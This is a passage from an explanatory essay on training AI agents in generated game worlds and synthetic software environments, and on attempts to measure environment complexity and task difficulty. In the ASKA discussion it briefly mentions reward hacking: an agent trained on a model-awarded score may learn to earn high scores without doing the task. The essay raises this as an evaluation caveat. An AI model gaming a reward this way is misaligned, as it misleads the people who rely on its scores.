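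One reason for caution is that people don't stay beginners for long. The team had to record first attempts because players understood a game after two or three tasks. Minecraft and ASKA also have a lot in common with the training games, which likewise involve gathering materials and building things. The Gunk, an adventure game about cleaning up a planet with a suction device, is less similar. SIMA 2 got through the game's first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving it instructions, and worked out how to use the device from the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen.

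### Training inside generated worlds

Commercial games are varied but limited in number. DeepMind's Genie 3, a world model from 2025, generates a new environment from a text description and updates the picture as a user or agent moves through it. Ball and Spencer, in *Genie 3*, say this makes it possible to train agents in an "unlimited curriculum" of environments. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis describes SIMA's training in Genie 3's environments as "one AI playing in the mind of another AI," as quoted in TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025).

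An agent also needs a reward. XLand's software tracks the position of every cube, so it can check whether a goal has been met. Genie 3 only generates what happens next and, as TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* notes, has no information about the agent's goal. The SIMA Team therefore used one Gemini model to propose tasks that look achievable and another to score a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores matched a small set of human judgments.

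SIMA 2 practised in city scenes generated by Genie 3, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the test tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom. So some of what it learned in one kind of generated world carried over to another, but the tasks mainly involved navigating to something.

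The team ran the same process in ASKA, using a fixed set of tasks. SIMA 2 succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them at first and on all of them by the end, with a higher average score than experienced human players. But the Gemini model that awarded those scores had also supplied the rewards in training, and an agent trained on an automatic score may learn to earn high scores without doing the task.

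A further experiment in ASKA gives better evidence because its result can be checked without relying on Gemini's assessment of the video. After practising on tasks that Gemini set, SIMA 2 followed a person's instructions through the early stages of the game and built a shelter within an hour. The original SIMA 2 did not get nearly as far.

### When the generated physics is wrong

A generated world can also teach an agent things that are false. Genie 4, announced in October 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*), adds sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement. But Google DeepMind warns on its *Genie 4* page that objects can change or fail to persist as a simulation goes on, and that interactions among several agents remain difficult to model. Sessions last about a minute, compared with a few minutes for Genie 3, according to The Decoder. Google DeepMind has begun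 experimenting with Genie 4 for robotics and lists training agents like SIMA as a future application.

A robot can practise picking up a cup in a minute, but not clearing a kitchen. If cups sometimes vanish when the robot looks away, it may learn not to look for them.

Supporters can reply that Tobin and colleagues' textures were also wrong, yet their network still worked on real objects. This reply works when errors vary from one world to the next, because an agent then gains nothing by relying on them, but not when an error is the same in every world. If water pours slightly too slowly in every generated kitchen, a robot will learn to tilt the jug too far, and training in more kitchens will reinforce the habit. Engineers can find such errors by comparing the simulator with a real robot, but that requires some of the real experience that simulation was meant to replace.

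### Thousands of environments for language-model agents

Physics matters less for agents that work through software. They train in copies or imitations of systems such as databases, search engines and booking systems, with tasks and a way to check the result. In a booking task, for example, a program can easily verify that the right passenger has the right seat.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that people use "environment scaling" to mean different things. For an airline booking agent, it could mean more attempts at the same bookings, new bookings under the same rules, or new airlines with different tools and refund policies. Only the last exposes the agent to changes in the rules, and the paper reports that the performance of current language agents often collapses when rules change.

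*Agent-World* (2026) reports that a model's average score on four separate tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments increased from zero to 1,978. The tests covered databases, web search, airline customer service and tasks that take several rounds of tool use. All four scores improved, but about half of the average gain came from web search, which rose from 7% to 47%. Most of the improvement came with the first 500 environments.

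*EnvFactory* (2026) also found diminishing returns as it went from 50 environments to 75 and then to 85, though the last step would be expected to bring a smaller gain because it added only ten environments. Its 85 carefully checked environments produced better scores than much larger collections, so the number of environments is a poor measure of variety. An agent may learn less from a thousand booking systems that differ only in their names than from ten that work differently.

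Developers can also use a language model to simulate the environment. The agent issues a command, and the model predicts what the software would return. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) simulated 4,000 environments of a kind missing from the simulator's training. Agents that practised in them gained 4.3 points on one test and 7.1 on another. The gains shrank when the simulator did not receive a detailed description of the starting situation, so somebody still has to supply part of each environment.

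Some of these worlds were entirely fictional, and agents that trained in them became better at real searches. One advantage of invented facts is that the agent cannot answer from memory and has to look them up. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained small language models to answer questions about one invented universe, varying how many facts a model had to connect. Qwen models learned to search more often as the questions got harder, and did the same in a new universe and in one ten times larger. These universes shared no facts with the first, so the models had learned how to search.

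The benefit depended on the model. A Llama model increased its searches only up to a point, and a Phi model did not adjust them to the difficulty at all. The new universes had different facts but kept the same kind of question and the same way of searching, which makes moving to them easier than moving to an airline with different tools.

### What a generator leaves out

These results support the view that variety in training helps an agent in environments it has not seen, but they do not settle how different those environments can be from the ones it trained on. Sutton's complaint that a small program can produce only a small world fits AdA quite well. AdA's progress levelled off partly because there was too little left to learn from XLand, and it failed at a task that required a tool. The slower gains after 500 environments in Agent-World may have a similar cause, if the later environments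 mostly repeated what the agent had learned from the earlier ones.

One reply is to use a richer generator. Hughes and colleagues suggest training agents on the internet, which people keep adding to. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist on the SIMA Team, proposed a generator that could produce any type of environment, and the team cites his proposal and presents Genie as such a generator. This seems to overstate what Genie can do. Genie learned from existing material, so whatever is rare there is likely to be rare or badly simulated in the worlds it makes. An open-world agent needs practice with these rare cases, such as unusual road layouts and broken appliances.

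The better reply is that an agent does not have to encounter everything in training if training has taught it how to investigate. The improvised ramp in XLand and AdA's ability to discover hidden rules are examples of this. But AdA's failure with the tool shows that the habit of investigating can be limited to the kinds of things an agent has investigated before.

Researchers could test this reply by removing one kind of situation, such as tool use, from every training environment. They would train some agents on a few of the remaining kinds and others on many, with the same total practice, and then measure how quickly each group learned to use a tool. AdA's two task pools differed in size but came from the same generator. The SIMA Team separated city scenes from natural ones but compared an agent before and after practice, so its result shows that practice transfers, but not whether broader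 practice transfers further.

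## Whether complexity can be measured from the environment alone

To compare the environments an agent trains in with those it will face, researchers need to measure how complex each one is. Game researchers have long done this by counting positions and moves. More recently, researchers in a US defence programme on novelty tried to extend such counts to every kind of environment, so that developers could predict how much harder a street or an ocean would be than a simulator.

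### Counting positions and games

The state-space complexity of a game is the number of positions that can arise in it. In tic-tac-toe, each of the nine squares holds a cross, a nought or nothing, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions. Many of these can never occur, such as a board with five crosses and no noughts, and removing them leaves 5,478. Chess has about 10⁴⁴ positions and Go about 10¹⁷⁰. Researchers usually give only the exponent, so chess is said to have a state-space complexity of 44.

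Game-tree complexity is roughly the number of ways a game can unfold. In tic-tac-toe, the first player can choose from nine squares, the second from eight, and so on, which gives an upper bound of 9! = 362,880 games, or about 10⁵·⁶. The exact number is 255,168, because some games end before the board is full. For longer games, researchers estimate the number as bᵈ, where b is the average number of legal moves per turn and d is the number of moves in a typical game, counting each player's moves separately.

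- Chess has about 35 legal moves at a time, and a game lasts about 80 moves, so the estimate is 35⁸⁰, or about 10¹²³.
- Go has about 250 legal moves at a time, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so the estimate is 250¹⁵⁰, or about 10³⁶⁰.

These figures are very rough. Some researchers put the average game of Go at 211 moves, which raises the estimate to about 10⁵⁰⁶. The two estimates for Go differ by a factor of 10¹⁴⁶, which is larger than the game tree of chess.

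The counts show that no program could play chess or Go by examining every possible game, but they are less informative about how hard a game is. Gomoku, or five in a row, has about 10¹⁰⁵ positions on a 15-by-15 board, far more than chess. Yet researchers solved gomoku in the 1990s by proving that the first player can always win, while nobody has solved chess.

### Extending the counts beyond games

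*Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes measures of complexity for any domain, which roughly means an environment and the tasks in it. One example is an underwater robot whose planning software worked in a simulator, where a change in the sensor readings always meant that something relevant had changed. In the sea, the readings also varied because of noise, so the software kept finding discrepancies and replanning, which can make a robot freeze or drift off course. The engineers solved the problem by simplifying the readings before they reached the planner. Doctor and colleagues want developers to be able to anticipate such problems by comparing the complexity of the simulated and real domains.

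They divide complexity into an intrinsic part, which a domain has by itself, and an extrinsic part, which depends on the agent and its skills. The intrinsic part has two components:

- The environment space contains the objects, other agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events in the environment.
- The task solution space contains the possible ways to complete a particular task.

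The extrinsic part has four:

- The performance space is the range of scores the agent can get.
- The goal space contains the goals it could pursue.
- The planning space contains the plans it could make.
- The skills space contains the physical and mental abilities it needs. A rock in the path matters to a robot vacuum cleaner but not to a robot bulldozer.

One of the two intrinsic components can increase while the other decreases. A boulder adds an object to a maze, but if it blocks a wrong turning, it leaves fewer paths to search.

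Intrinsic and extrinsic complexity are hard to separate even for board games. Doctor and colleagues class state-space complexity as intrinsic but game-tree complexity as extrinsic, because it includes the average length of a game, which depends on the players. So one of the two standard counts does not strictly measure the environment alone.

### Dimensionality, sparsity and diversity

Doctor and colleagues sort their measures into three families. Dimensionality is the size of the domain. For games, they use the state-space and game-tree counts. For a collection of images, they use

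D = log₁₀(pixels × channels × classes × pixel values × images).

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels per image, three colour channels, ten object classes and 256 values per pixel, so D is 11.67. This figure is not comparable with a game's exponent, which comes from counting every possible position. The equivalent for CIFAR-10 would be to count every possible picture of that size, and there are 256³⁰⁷² of those, or about 10⁷³⁹⁸.

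Sparsity is how rare successful strategies are, or how thinly the useful information is spread. The main measure is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth. Sort N values from the smallest, c₁, to the largest, c_N, and call their total C. Then

S = 1 − 2 Σ (cₖ / C) × (N − k + ½) / N,

where the sum runs over every k from 1 to N. If four values are equal, S is 0. If three are zero and the fourth holds everything, S is 0.75, and with more values it gets closer to 1.

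Doctor and colleagues calculate sparsity differently across domains. They use the Gini index for CIFAR-10, the share of blank pixels for images of handwritten digits, and the share of successful action sequences for some games. A high Gini index means high sparsity, but a high share of successful sequences means low sparsity.

Diversity is how varied the domain is. Possible measures include the variance, the number of distinct attributes and the average distance between items, but the case studies mostly use normalized entropy:

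H / log₂ N, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Here N is the number of possible outcomes and pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. The result is 1 if all outcomes are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. Doctor and colleagues say that diversity is highest when the result is near 0.5, so they interpret CIFAR-10's 0.925 as low diversity.

They do not apply this rule to Monopoly, where they take an entropy of 1 as a sign of high complexity. Four evenly matched players produce this value because each wins a quarter of the time. If one player has a strategy that wins 80% of games and the others split the rest equally, the entropy falls to 0.52. By the rule for the photographs, the lopsided contest would be more diverse than the even one.

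### Balancing a pole

CartPole, a standard test in reinforcement learning, is simple enough to show how the measures work. A pole stands on a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. In the three-dimensional version, the cart moves around a floor, the pole can fall in any direction, and balls move through the space.

Positions, angles and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many states unless these quantities are divided into steps. Doctor and colleagues allow 100 values each for the cart's position and the pole's angle, and 10 each for their velocities. The two-dimensional version then has 100 × 10 × 100 × 10 = 10⁶ states, a state-space complexity of 6. The three-dimensional version with one ball has eight quantities with 100 values each and eight with 10, which gives 10²⁴ states.

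For the game tree, Doctor and colleagues assume that a game lasts at most 100 time steps. With two actions, the number of possible games of all lengths up to that limit is 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. With four actions, it is about 10⁶⁰. These figures depend on some questionable choices. The usual formula uses the average length of a game, which they estimate at 50 steps. Using that average would halve the exponents to 15 and 30. They also report an entropy of 2.32 bits for the actions in three dimensions, which matches five equally likely actions, not four. With five actions and 100 steps, the exponent would be 70 instead of 60.

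They then made a third version by raising gravity in the two-dimensional game from 9.8 to 250 metres per second squared. At that strength, a pole left alone topples in about a fifth of the time. Earlier experiments had found that the change roughly halved the average performance of a deep Q-network, a common type of learning agent. The measures hardly responded:

| | Two dimensions | Two dimensions, high gravity | Three dimensions |
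|---|---|---|---|
| State-space complexity (power of ten) | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Game-tree complexity (power of ten) | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Share of action sequences that succeed | 0.117 | 0.112 | 0.054 |
| Gini index of trained agents' scores | 0.092 | 0.097 | 0.026 |
| Entropy of what the agent observes (bits) | 20.6 | 17.6 | 100.0 |

Stronger gravity adds no states or actions, so the two counts stay the same. The sparsity figures change by about 5%. The entropy falls by 14%, which if anything suggests that the game has become simpler.

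The measures differ between two and three dimensions, but not always in a meaningful way. The share of successful action sequences roughly halves in three dimensions, so success is rarer. The Gini index also falls, which should mean that sparsity is lower. But Doctor and colleagues calculated this index from the scores of about 1,400 trained agents per version, and a low value means only that the agents scored about the same, whether well or badly. The entropy figure is a total over everything the agent observes, so it tends to rise whenever there is more to observe.

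Doctor and colleagues define complexity as the space of possibilities, and difficulty as the challenge that a particular novelty poses within that space. They could therefore reply that gravity changed the game's difficulty and not its complexity. This makes the gravity result consistent with their framework, but it also makes the framework less useful, because a developer who relied on these measures would have had no warning of a change that halved an agent's performance. Doctor and colleagues also describe a measure based on the smallest agent that can reach a given score. That measure does respond to gravity, but it depends on the agent as well as the environment.

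### Why the counts fail on a street

The pole example shows the main problem with counting states in the real world, which is that the count depends on how finely engineers divide each quantity. If they divided every quantity ten times more finely, the number of states would rise from 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ in two dimensions and from 10²⁴ to 10⁴⁰ in three, although the cart and pole would behave the same. Monopoly gets about 10⁸⁰ states, compared with 10⁴⁴ for chess, partly because each amount of money that a player or the bank might hold counts as a separate state.

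Doctor and colleagues recommend dividing quantities finely enough to distinguish the states that matter for the task. An agent that knows only whether the cart is on the left, in the middle or on the right may be unable to balance the pole, while one that knows the cart's position to the thousandth has more detail than it needs. This is good engineering advice, but it makes the count depend on someone's judgment about what matters.

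The count also depends on a closed list of what can vary. In the three-dimensional game, every extra ball adds 9 to the exponent, even if it never comes near the cart. Every yes-or-no fact about a street, such as whether a worker is holding a sign, adds at least one entry to the engineers' list and up to 0.3 to the exponent. The total would therefore depend more on how long the engineers kept writing than on the street. Anything nobody thought of adds nothing, so the engineers can count only the states of what Savage called a small world. Doctor and colleagues leave open how to compare domains with infinitely many states.

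Even a perfect count of an environment's states would not show how hard a particular task is. Doctor and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has to move forward one metre. The task is trivial if the car has a command for it, even though the car's surroundings may contain thousands of kinds of object. Chess has only a few kinds of object, but beating a strong opponent is much harder. The car example assumes that the road is clear. If a child is standing in front of the car, that one detail matters, and knowing the number of states does not help the car find it.

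Another of their case studies has the opposite problem, because the count makes a manageable task look impossibly hard. In Polycraft World, a version of Minecraft, an agent has to make a pogo stick by collecting materials, trading and crafting parts. It can choose from about 43 actions at each step, and successful agents take about 500 steps. That gives 43⁵⁰⁰ possible games, or about 10⁸¹⁷, far more than either estimate for Go. That doesn't make the task harder than mastering Go, because many of the possible games differ only in details such as which way the agent walked around a tree.

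Sparsity has the same weakness. Doctor and colleagues imagine an agent that has to walk 12 steps to a tree and chop it. If the agent gets exactly 13 actions, 792 of the 43¹³ possible sequences succeed, or about 5 in every 10¹⁹. An agent that chooses actions at random would almost never succeed, but the task is easy for one that can see the tree and knows how to walk.

### Comparing the measures with trained agents

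Doctor and colleagues write that measures like theirs "could enable quantitative predictions of the difficulty posed to AI systems" that move to a new environment. They call their paper an early attempt and leave open whether tasks in a more complex domain are always harder or only harder on average. Their case studies show that the measures can be calculated for board games, simulations and datasets, but do not test whether the results predict how well agents do across those domains. No later study appears to have tested this.

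Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tested similar counts in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They listed every state in 155 small environments, including short stretches of Atari games and simple grid mazes, and checked whether several formulas could predict how long two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, needed to learn a perfect policy. A formula based on the size of the game tree had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with PPO's learning time and 0.15 with DQN's. (A correlation of 1 would mean the formula put the environments in exactly the right order.) A formula based on the number of states did little better, at 0.26 and 0.31.

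In the Atari game Freeway, for example, the player has to cross a busy road. An agent that tried action sequences blindly could need about 10²⁵ steps to master the first 50 moves. Both algorithms mastered them in under 1.5 million steps.

The formulas do badly because they ignore where the rewards are. For example, an agent might play a game in which it presses one of three buttons 50 times. In one version, only one sequence of presses earns a point, so the agent has to find it by luck. In a second version, every correct press earns a point, so the agent can learn the presses one at a time. The first version is practically impossible and the second is easy, even though both have the same game tree.

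Laidlaw and colleagues propose a measure called the effective horizon that captures this difference. It is roughly how many moves ahead an agent has to search exhaustively if it estimates what comes afterwards by playing at random. In the button game, the effective horizon is close to 50 moves when only one sequence earns a point, but only a few moves when every correct press earns one. A formula based on the effective horizon had a correlation of 0.81 with PPO's learning time and 0.74 with DQN's.

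So researchers can predict difficulty quite well from an environment and its rewards, at least in small closed games. But calculating the effective horizon requires a complete table of states, which nobody has for a real street. The environments were also deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always had the same result, so an agent could succeed by memorizing one sequence of actions. An agent in an open world depends heavily on generalization, which means applying what worked in one state to similar states, and the measure does not account for this.

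Predictions also get worse when they span different kinds of environment. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) trained DQN agents on many variants of two small grid worlds, Freeway and Breakout. They tried to predict each agent's regret (the reward it missed while learning) from the effective horizon and two other measures of the environment. A single model for all four kinds of environment explained only 9% of the variation in regret, even though it also included the kind of environment and how the agent observed it. Separate models for each kind explained between 42% and 96%.

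One reason is that the same game can be easy or hard depending on what the agent sees. Conserva and colleagues gave some agents a picture of the game and others a list of numbers that described its state completely. In Freeway and Breakout, agents did worse with the numbers, but in the simpler grid world they did worse with the picture. The game was identical in each comparison, so no measure of its states and rewards could explain the difference. The underwater robot's trouble similarly came from the way its sensors presented the sea. Conserva and colleagues tested only four kinds of game, but their results are still the most direct evidence that measures of this type do not transfer from one domain to another.

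Researchers can also estimate difficulty without listing any states. In *Policy Information Capacity*, Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021) ran thousands of untrained networks with random weights on each task. They reasoned that if the choice of weights strongly affects the result, a learning algorithm should be able to find good ones. One version of their measure correlated at 0.81 with the scores of a range of trained agents on 12 standard control tasks. These scores did not simply follow the number of quantities an agent observes or controls, which is further evidence against judging difficulty by size.

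Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, tested this approach on simulated robot-arm tasks whose order of difficulty is known. An arm with two joints is harder to control than an arm with one, and an agent learns more easily with continuous feedback as it approaches the target than with a signal only on arrival. Trained agents confirmed both expectations. But with continuous feedback, one of Furuta and colleagues' measures ranked the two-joint arm as easiest. The measure that had done well on the 12 tasks rated the two-joint arm as easier without continuous feedback than with it. Nkhumise and colleagues suspect that random networks are a poor guide to difficulty when good policies are rare, because nearly all of them fail in much the same way.

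Developers of environments for language-model agents have not agreed on how to measure complexity. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), some report structural counts, such as tools, steps or lines of code, while others set the difficulty by testing how well strong models or people perform.

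## Whether complexity can be measured by what it takes to succeed

The number of states in an environment is a poor predictor of its difficulty, so some researchers measure complexity by how large a successful agent has to be, how long it takes to find one, or which abilities it uses. Several of these proposals respond to a formula for rating agents in which each environment's complexity depends only on the environment itself.

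### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every environment μ whose behaviour a computer could calculate, including those that involve chance. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's description length in bits, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

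Two of their toy environments show the effect of this weighting. In the first, the agent can go up or down, and it earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. In the second, it stands at the foot of a playground slide. Resting earns a small reward. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns 16 times what resting would have earned then. An agent that looks only one turn ahead rests forever and collects less than a fifth as much as one that keeps climbing and sliding.

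Suppose the shortest program for the up-and-down game is 20 bits long and the shortest program for the slide is 30. The slide then has 1/1,024 of the game's weight, so a perfect score of 1 on the slide would add less to an agent's total than a score of 0.001 in the game. If a realistic simulation of a road closure took a billion bits, its weight would be 2 to the power of minus one billion, and failing there would have no noticeable effect on an agent's universal intelligence. Long programs are so numerous that together they keep some of the weight, but hardly any of them simulate anything like a street.

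The weighting penalizes narrow skill. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very simple program that records which actions have earned rewards, because the simple program learns something in almost every environment while Deep Blue only plays chess.

They justify the weighting with Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone who is asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments in the definition but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

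Occam's razor is good advice for an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in. But someone buying a household robot knows it will work in a kitchen, and the kitchen matters just as much to the buyer even if it is hard to describe. The weighting therefore suits a definition of general learning ability better than a test of whether an agent is ready for a messy world. Legg and Hutter meant to define general learning ability, and they point out that an agent with a very high score would also have to do reasonably well in many complex environments.

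### Why nobody can compute K

To prove that a program is the shortest one that produces something, a researcher would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs run for a very long time, and no general method can tell whether they will ever stop. The length of any working program is an upper limit on K, the length of the shortest one, but a shorter program may exist.

Lower limits are even harder to establish. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Gregory Chaitin. For any system of mathematical proof, there is a number L such that nobody can use the system to prove that a particular string has a description length above L, although nearly all strings do. L is often no more than a few thousand bits. A video of a street almost certainly has a far greater description length, but nobody could prove this with such a system.

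K also depends on the programming language. If a language had a complete kitchen simulator as a built-in command, kitchens would be among the simplest environments. Switching languages changes K by no more than a fixed amount, but Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the switch can change which of two agents scores higher. They suggest using only simple languages and say nobody has found an elegant solution.

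*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) presents a practical test that avoids computing Kolmogorov complexity (K). The test generates random programs, uses them as environments and averages the agent's scores. Short programs come up more often, so they automatically get more weight. A longer test would still sample from the same distribution, so it would not be much more likely to include an environment like a kitchen.

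### The smallest policy that works

Legg and Hutter distinguish complexity from difficulty. They imagine a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It has a long description, but even an agent that does nothing succeeds. They suggest that a problem is hard if its simplest good solution is complex.

Pereyda and Holder (2021), in *Measuring the Complexity of Domains Used to Evaluate AI Systems*, turn this idea into a measure. They could have used the size of the smallest policy that reaches some target score, but they saw no good reason to prefer one target to another. They therefore add up the sizes over all possible scores. In simplified notation, the complexity of a domain is

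C = ∫ size(v) dv,

where size(v) is the size of the smallest policy that achieves score v, and v runs from the lowest possible score to the highest.

Suppose two tasks each require a network with 1,000 parameters for a perfect score. In the first, a network with 10 parameters can score up to 90%, and any higher score takes all 1,000. The task's complexity is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109. In the second, the small network can score only up to 20%, so the complexity is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1,000 = 802. A measure based only on perfect scores would rate the two tasks the same.

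Nobody can find the smallest policy for every score, so Pereyda and Holder estimated the curve. They generated neural networks with random numbers of layers and units and trained each for the same period. They then fitted a straight line to the networks' sizes and scores and used the area under it as their measure of complexity.

They did this for five datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (photographs), CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), and CartPole. As they had expected, CIFAR-100 came out as the most complex and CartPole as the simplest.

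In further tests, complexity also rose as it should when they included more of CIFAR-100's classes and when they made each push on CartPole's cart stronger, which makes it easier to overcorrect. The counts of states and games in the previous section did not change when Doctor and colleagues made the pole fall much faster, so a measure based on trained networks can detect a kind of difficulty that those counts miss.

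A comparison with Shannon entropy, a measure of unpredictability, is less convincing. Pereyda and Holder report that their measure agreed with the entropy of the images and labels to within its margin of error. But they say they added 3.32 bits for CIFAR-100's labels, which is the figure for 10 classes, rather than the 6.64 bits for 100 classes.

The experiment was also far from open-world conditions. Four of the five tasks were to classify small greyscale images. Pereyda and Holder made CartPole comparable by turning it into a classification task too, in which the network had to copy the moves of an agent that could already play. A network learning this way never has to recover from its own mistakes, which is much of what makes control difficult. All the agents were neural networks, and a large one that needed more training than the others would have looked worse than it was. The five results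 are also shares of a total, so adding a sixth dataset would change all of them. Pereyda and Holder warn that such relative figures may drift and propose measuring a large set of domains to create an absolute scale.

### Difficulty as search effort

A small policy can still be slow to succeed. Suppose two safes have six-digit codes, and one has dials that click at the right digit. The smallest policies that open them are about the same size. A short program can open the silent safe by trying codes one after another, which takes about 500,000 attempts on average. Another short program can open the clicking safe by turning each dial until it clicks, which takes about 33 digit tests on average.

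The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo proposed defining difficulty as the effort of finding a solution. As Pereyda and Holder explain, one way to make this exact is to use a search method that Leonid Levin devised in 1973. Levin's method runs all possible programs side by side and gives each one a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length. If a program of length l solves the problem in t steps, the method finds it after roughly 2ˡ × t steps. On a logarithmic scale, the effort is

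l + log₂ t,

for whichever solution makes this sum smallest. The term log₂ t is about 19 for the silent safe and 5 for the clicking one. The difference of 14 means that the silent safe takes about 15,000 times as much work.

Pereyda and Holder object that Levin's method is only one way to search and may not be the best, and that researchers can usually find only an upper limit on the effort. They leave search effort out of their own measure, arguing that it does not matter if it is the same for every policy and domain, but the example of the two safes shows that it can differ enormously.

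Levin's method starts with no knowledge, which is a larger problem for the open world. A person making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen doesn't search through all possible programs for doing so, because they already know what a kettle is. The effort required when starting with no knowledge may therefore be a poor guide to the effort required of an agent that has learned something.

### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

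Hernández-Orallo has since worked on a more practical approach with Zhou, Pacchiardi and other colleagues. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026) rates questions on 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it.

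In a classic psychology question, for example, someone moves Sally's marble while she is away, and the test-taker has to say where she will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for working with numbers. The volume scale separates length from other kinds of difficulty. Ten easy sums take longer than one and give more chances for a mistake, but they demand no more mathematical ability.

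Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks using written rubrics, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample. They then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time on questions that demand no more than that level on the other scales.

The scales help explain results that look contradictory. One small reasoning model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It got 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that typically require levels 2 and 1 respectively. It got 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, whose olympiad problems often require level 4 or 5. Whether this model "can reason" therefore depends on the level of reasoning a problem requires.

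Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model for each language model to predict its success on individual questions from the demand levels and how easy the answer is to guess. They report each predictor's accuracy as an AUROC, the probability that the predictor assigned a higher chance of success to a question the language model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

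The predictor based on demand levels averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of its training, and 0.75 when whole benchmarks were left out. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the text of each question also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on unseen ones. Predictions from demand levels therefore work fairly well on unfamiliar kinds of question, whereas the measures that Conserva and colleagues tested did badly across different kinds of game.

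In a 2025 preprint of the same title, Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for the drop on unseen benchmarks. Different benchmarks require different combinations of abilities, so the predictor had no training on some combinations. There were also too few questions hard enough that the best models failed them. The drop was largest for reasoning models.

The scales cover only text questions, which do not change while the model is answering them. They leave out most of navigation and all of robotics. To measure how hard it is to follow a worker's hand signal at a road closure, researchers would need to add ratings for seeing, moving and reacting in time, and then test whether those ratings predicted performance.

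### How much structure a limited learner can find

The demand scales apply to tasks with a right answer. Finzi and colleagues instead measure how much there is to learn from a dataset, whatever the learner will use it for. They call this amount epiplexity, from "epistemic complexity".

Imagine that a learner has to compress some data X. It first writes down a model P of the data and then uses P to encode whatever the model can't predict. The total length is

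|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the model in bits and the second term is the expected length of the encoded remainder. Among all the models that run within a time limit T, choose the one with the smallest total. Its length |P| is the epiplexity of the data, and the remainder is what looks random to a learner with that much computing time.

A string that repeats 01 has almost no epiplexity and almost no remainder. A million coin flips have a long remainder but almost no epiplexity, because no model helps to predict them. The same is true of the output of a good pseudorandom number generator. Its description length is tiny, but no learner with a realistic amount of computing can discover the short program that produces it.

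Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from how a network's prediction error falls during training. Suppose the error starts at 5 bits per word, falls steadily to 3 over the first million words and then stays there. Over those million words, it averages 1 bit per word above its final level, so the estimate is a million bits. They also describe a more rigorous method, which usually ranks datasets in a similar order. When they applied that method to equal amounts of web text, chess games and small images, text had the most epiplexity and images the least. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail.

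A very short program can produce data with a lot of epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues show this with rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify one. The researchers trained networks to predict a row 48 steps ahead. The networks soon predicted everything under rule 15, made no progress under rule 30, and kept improving slowly under rule 54 as they learned more patterns.

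This complicates Sutton's argument that a small program can produce only a small world. He is right if size means description length, but a learner that can't run the program far enough ahead may still have a lot to learn from its output. The patterns of rule 54 would not necessarily help a robot in a kitchen, though. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure is relevant to a later task.

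The benefit was uneven in their chess experiment. They trained some models to read a game's moves followed by the final position, and others to read the final position first and then work out the moves. The second order had higher epiplexity, and models trained on it were better at judging who was ahead in a position but no better at solving chess puzzles.

Developers might use the measure to choose training environments. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses it to choose and generate training data. Unlike the contents of a fixed dataset, an agent's observations depend on its actions. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) extends the idea to agents with a measure of how much information an agent's internal state contains about the hidden structure of its environment. Nobody can specify that structure for real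 places such as streets, so calculating the measure requires a benchmark whose designers can specify it.

### A measure that changes with the agent

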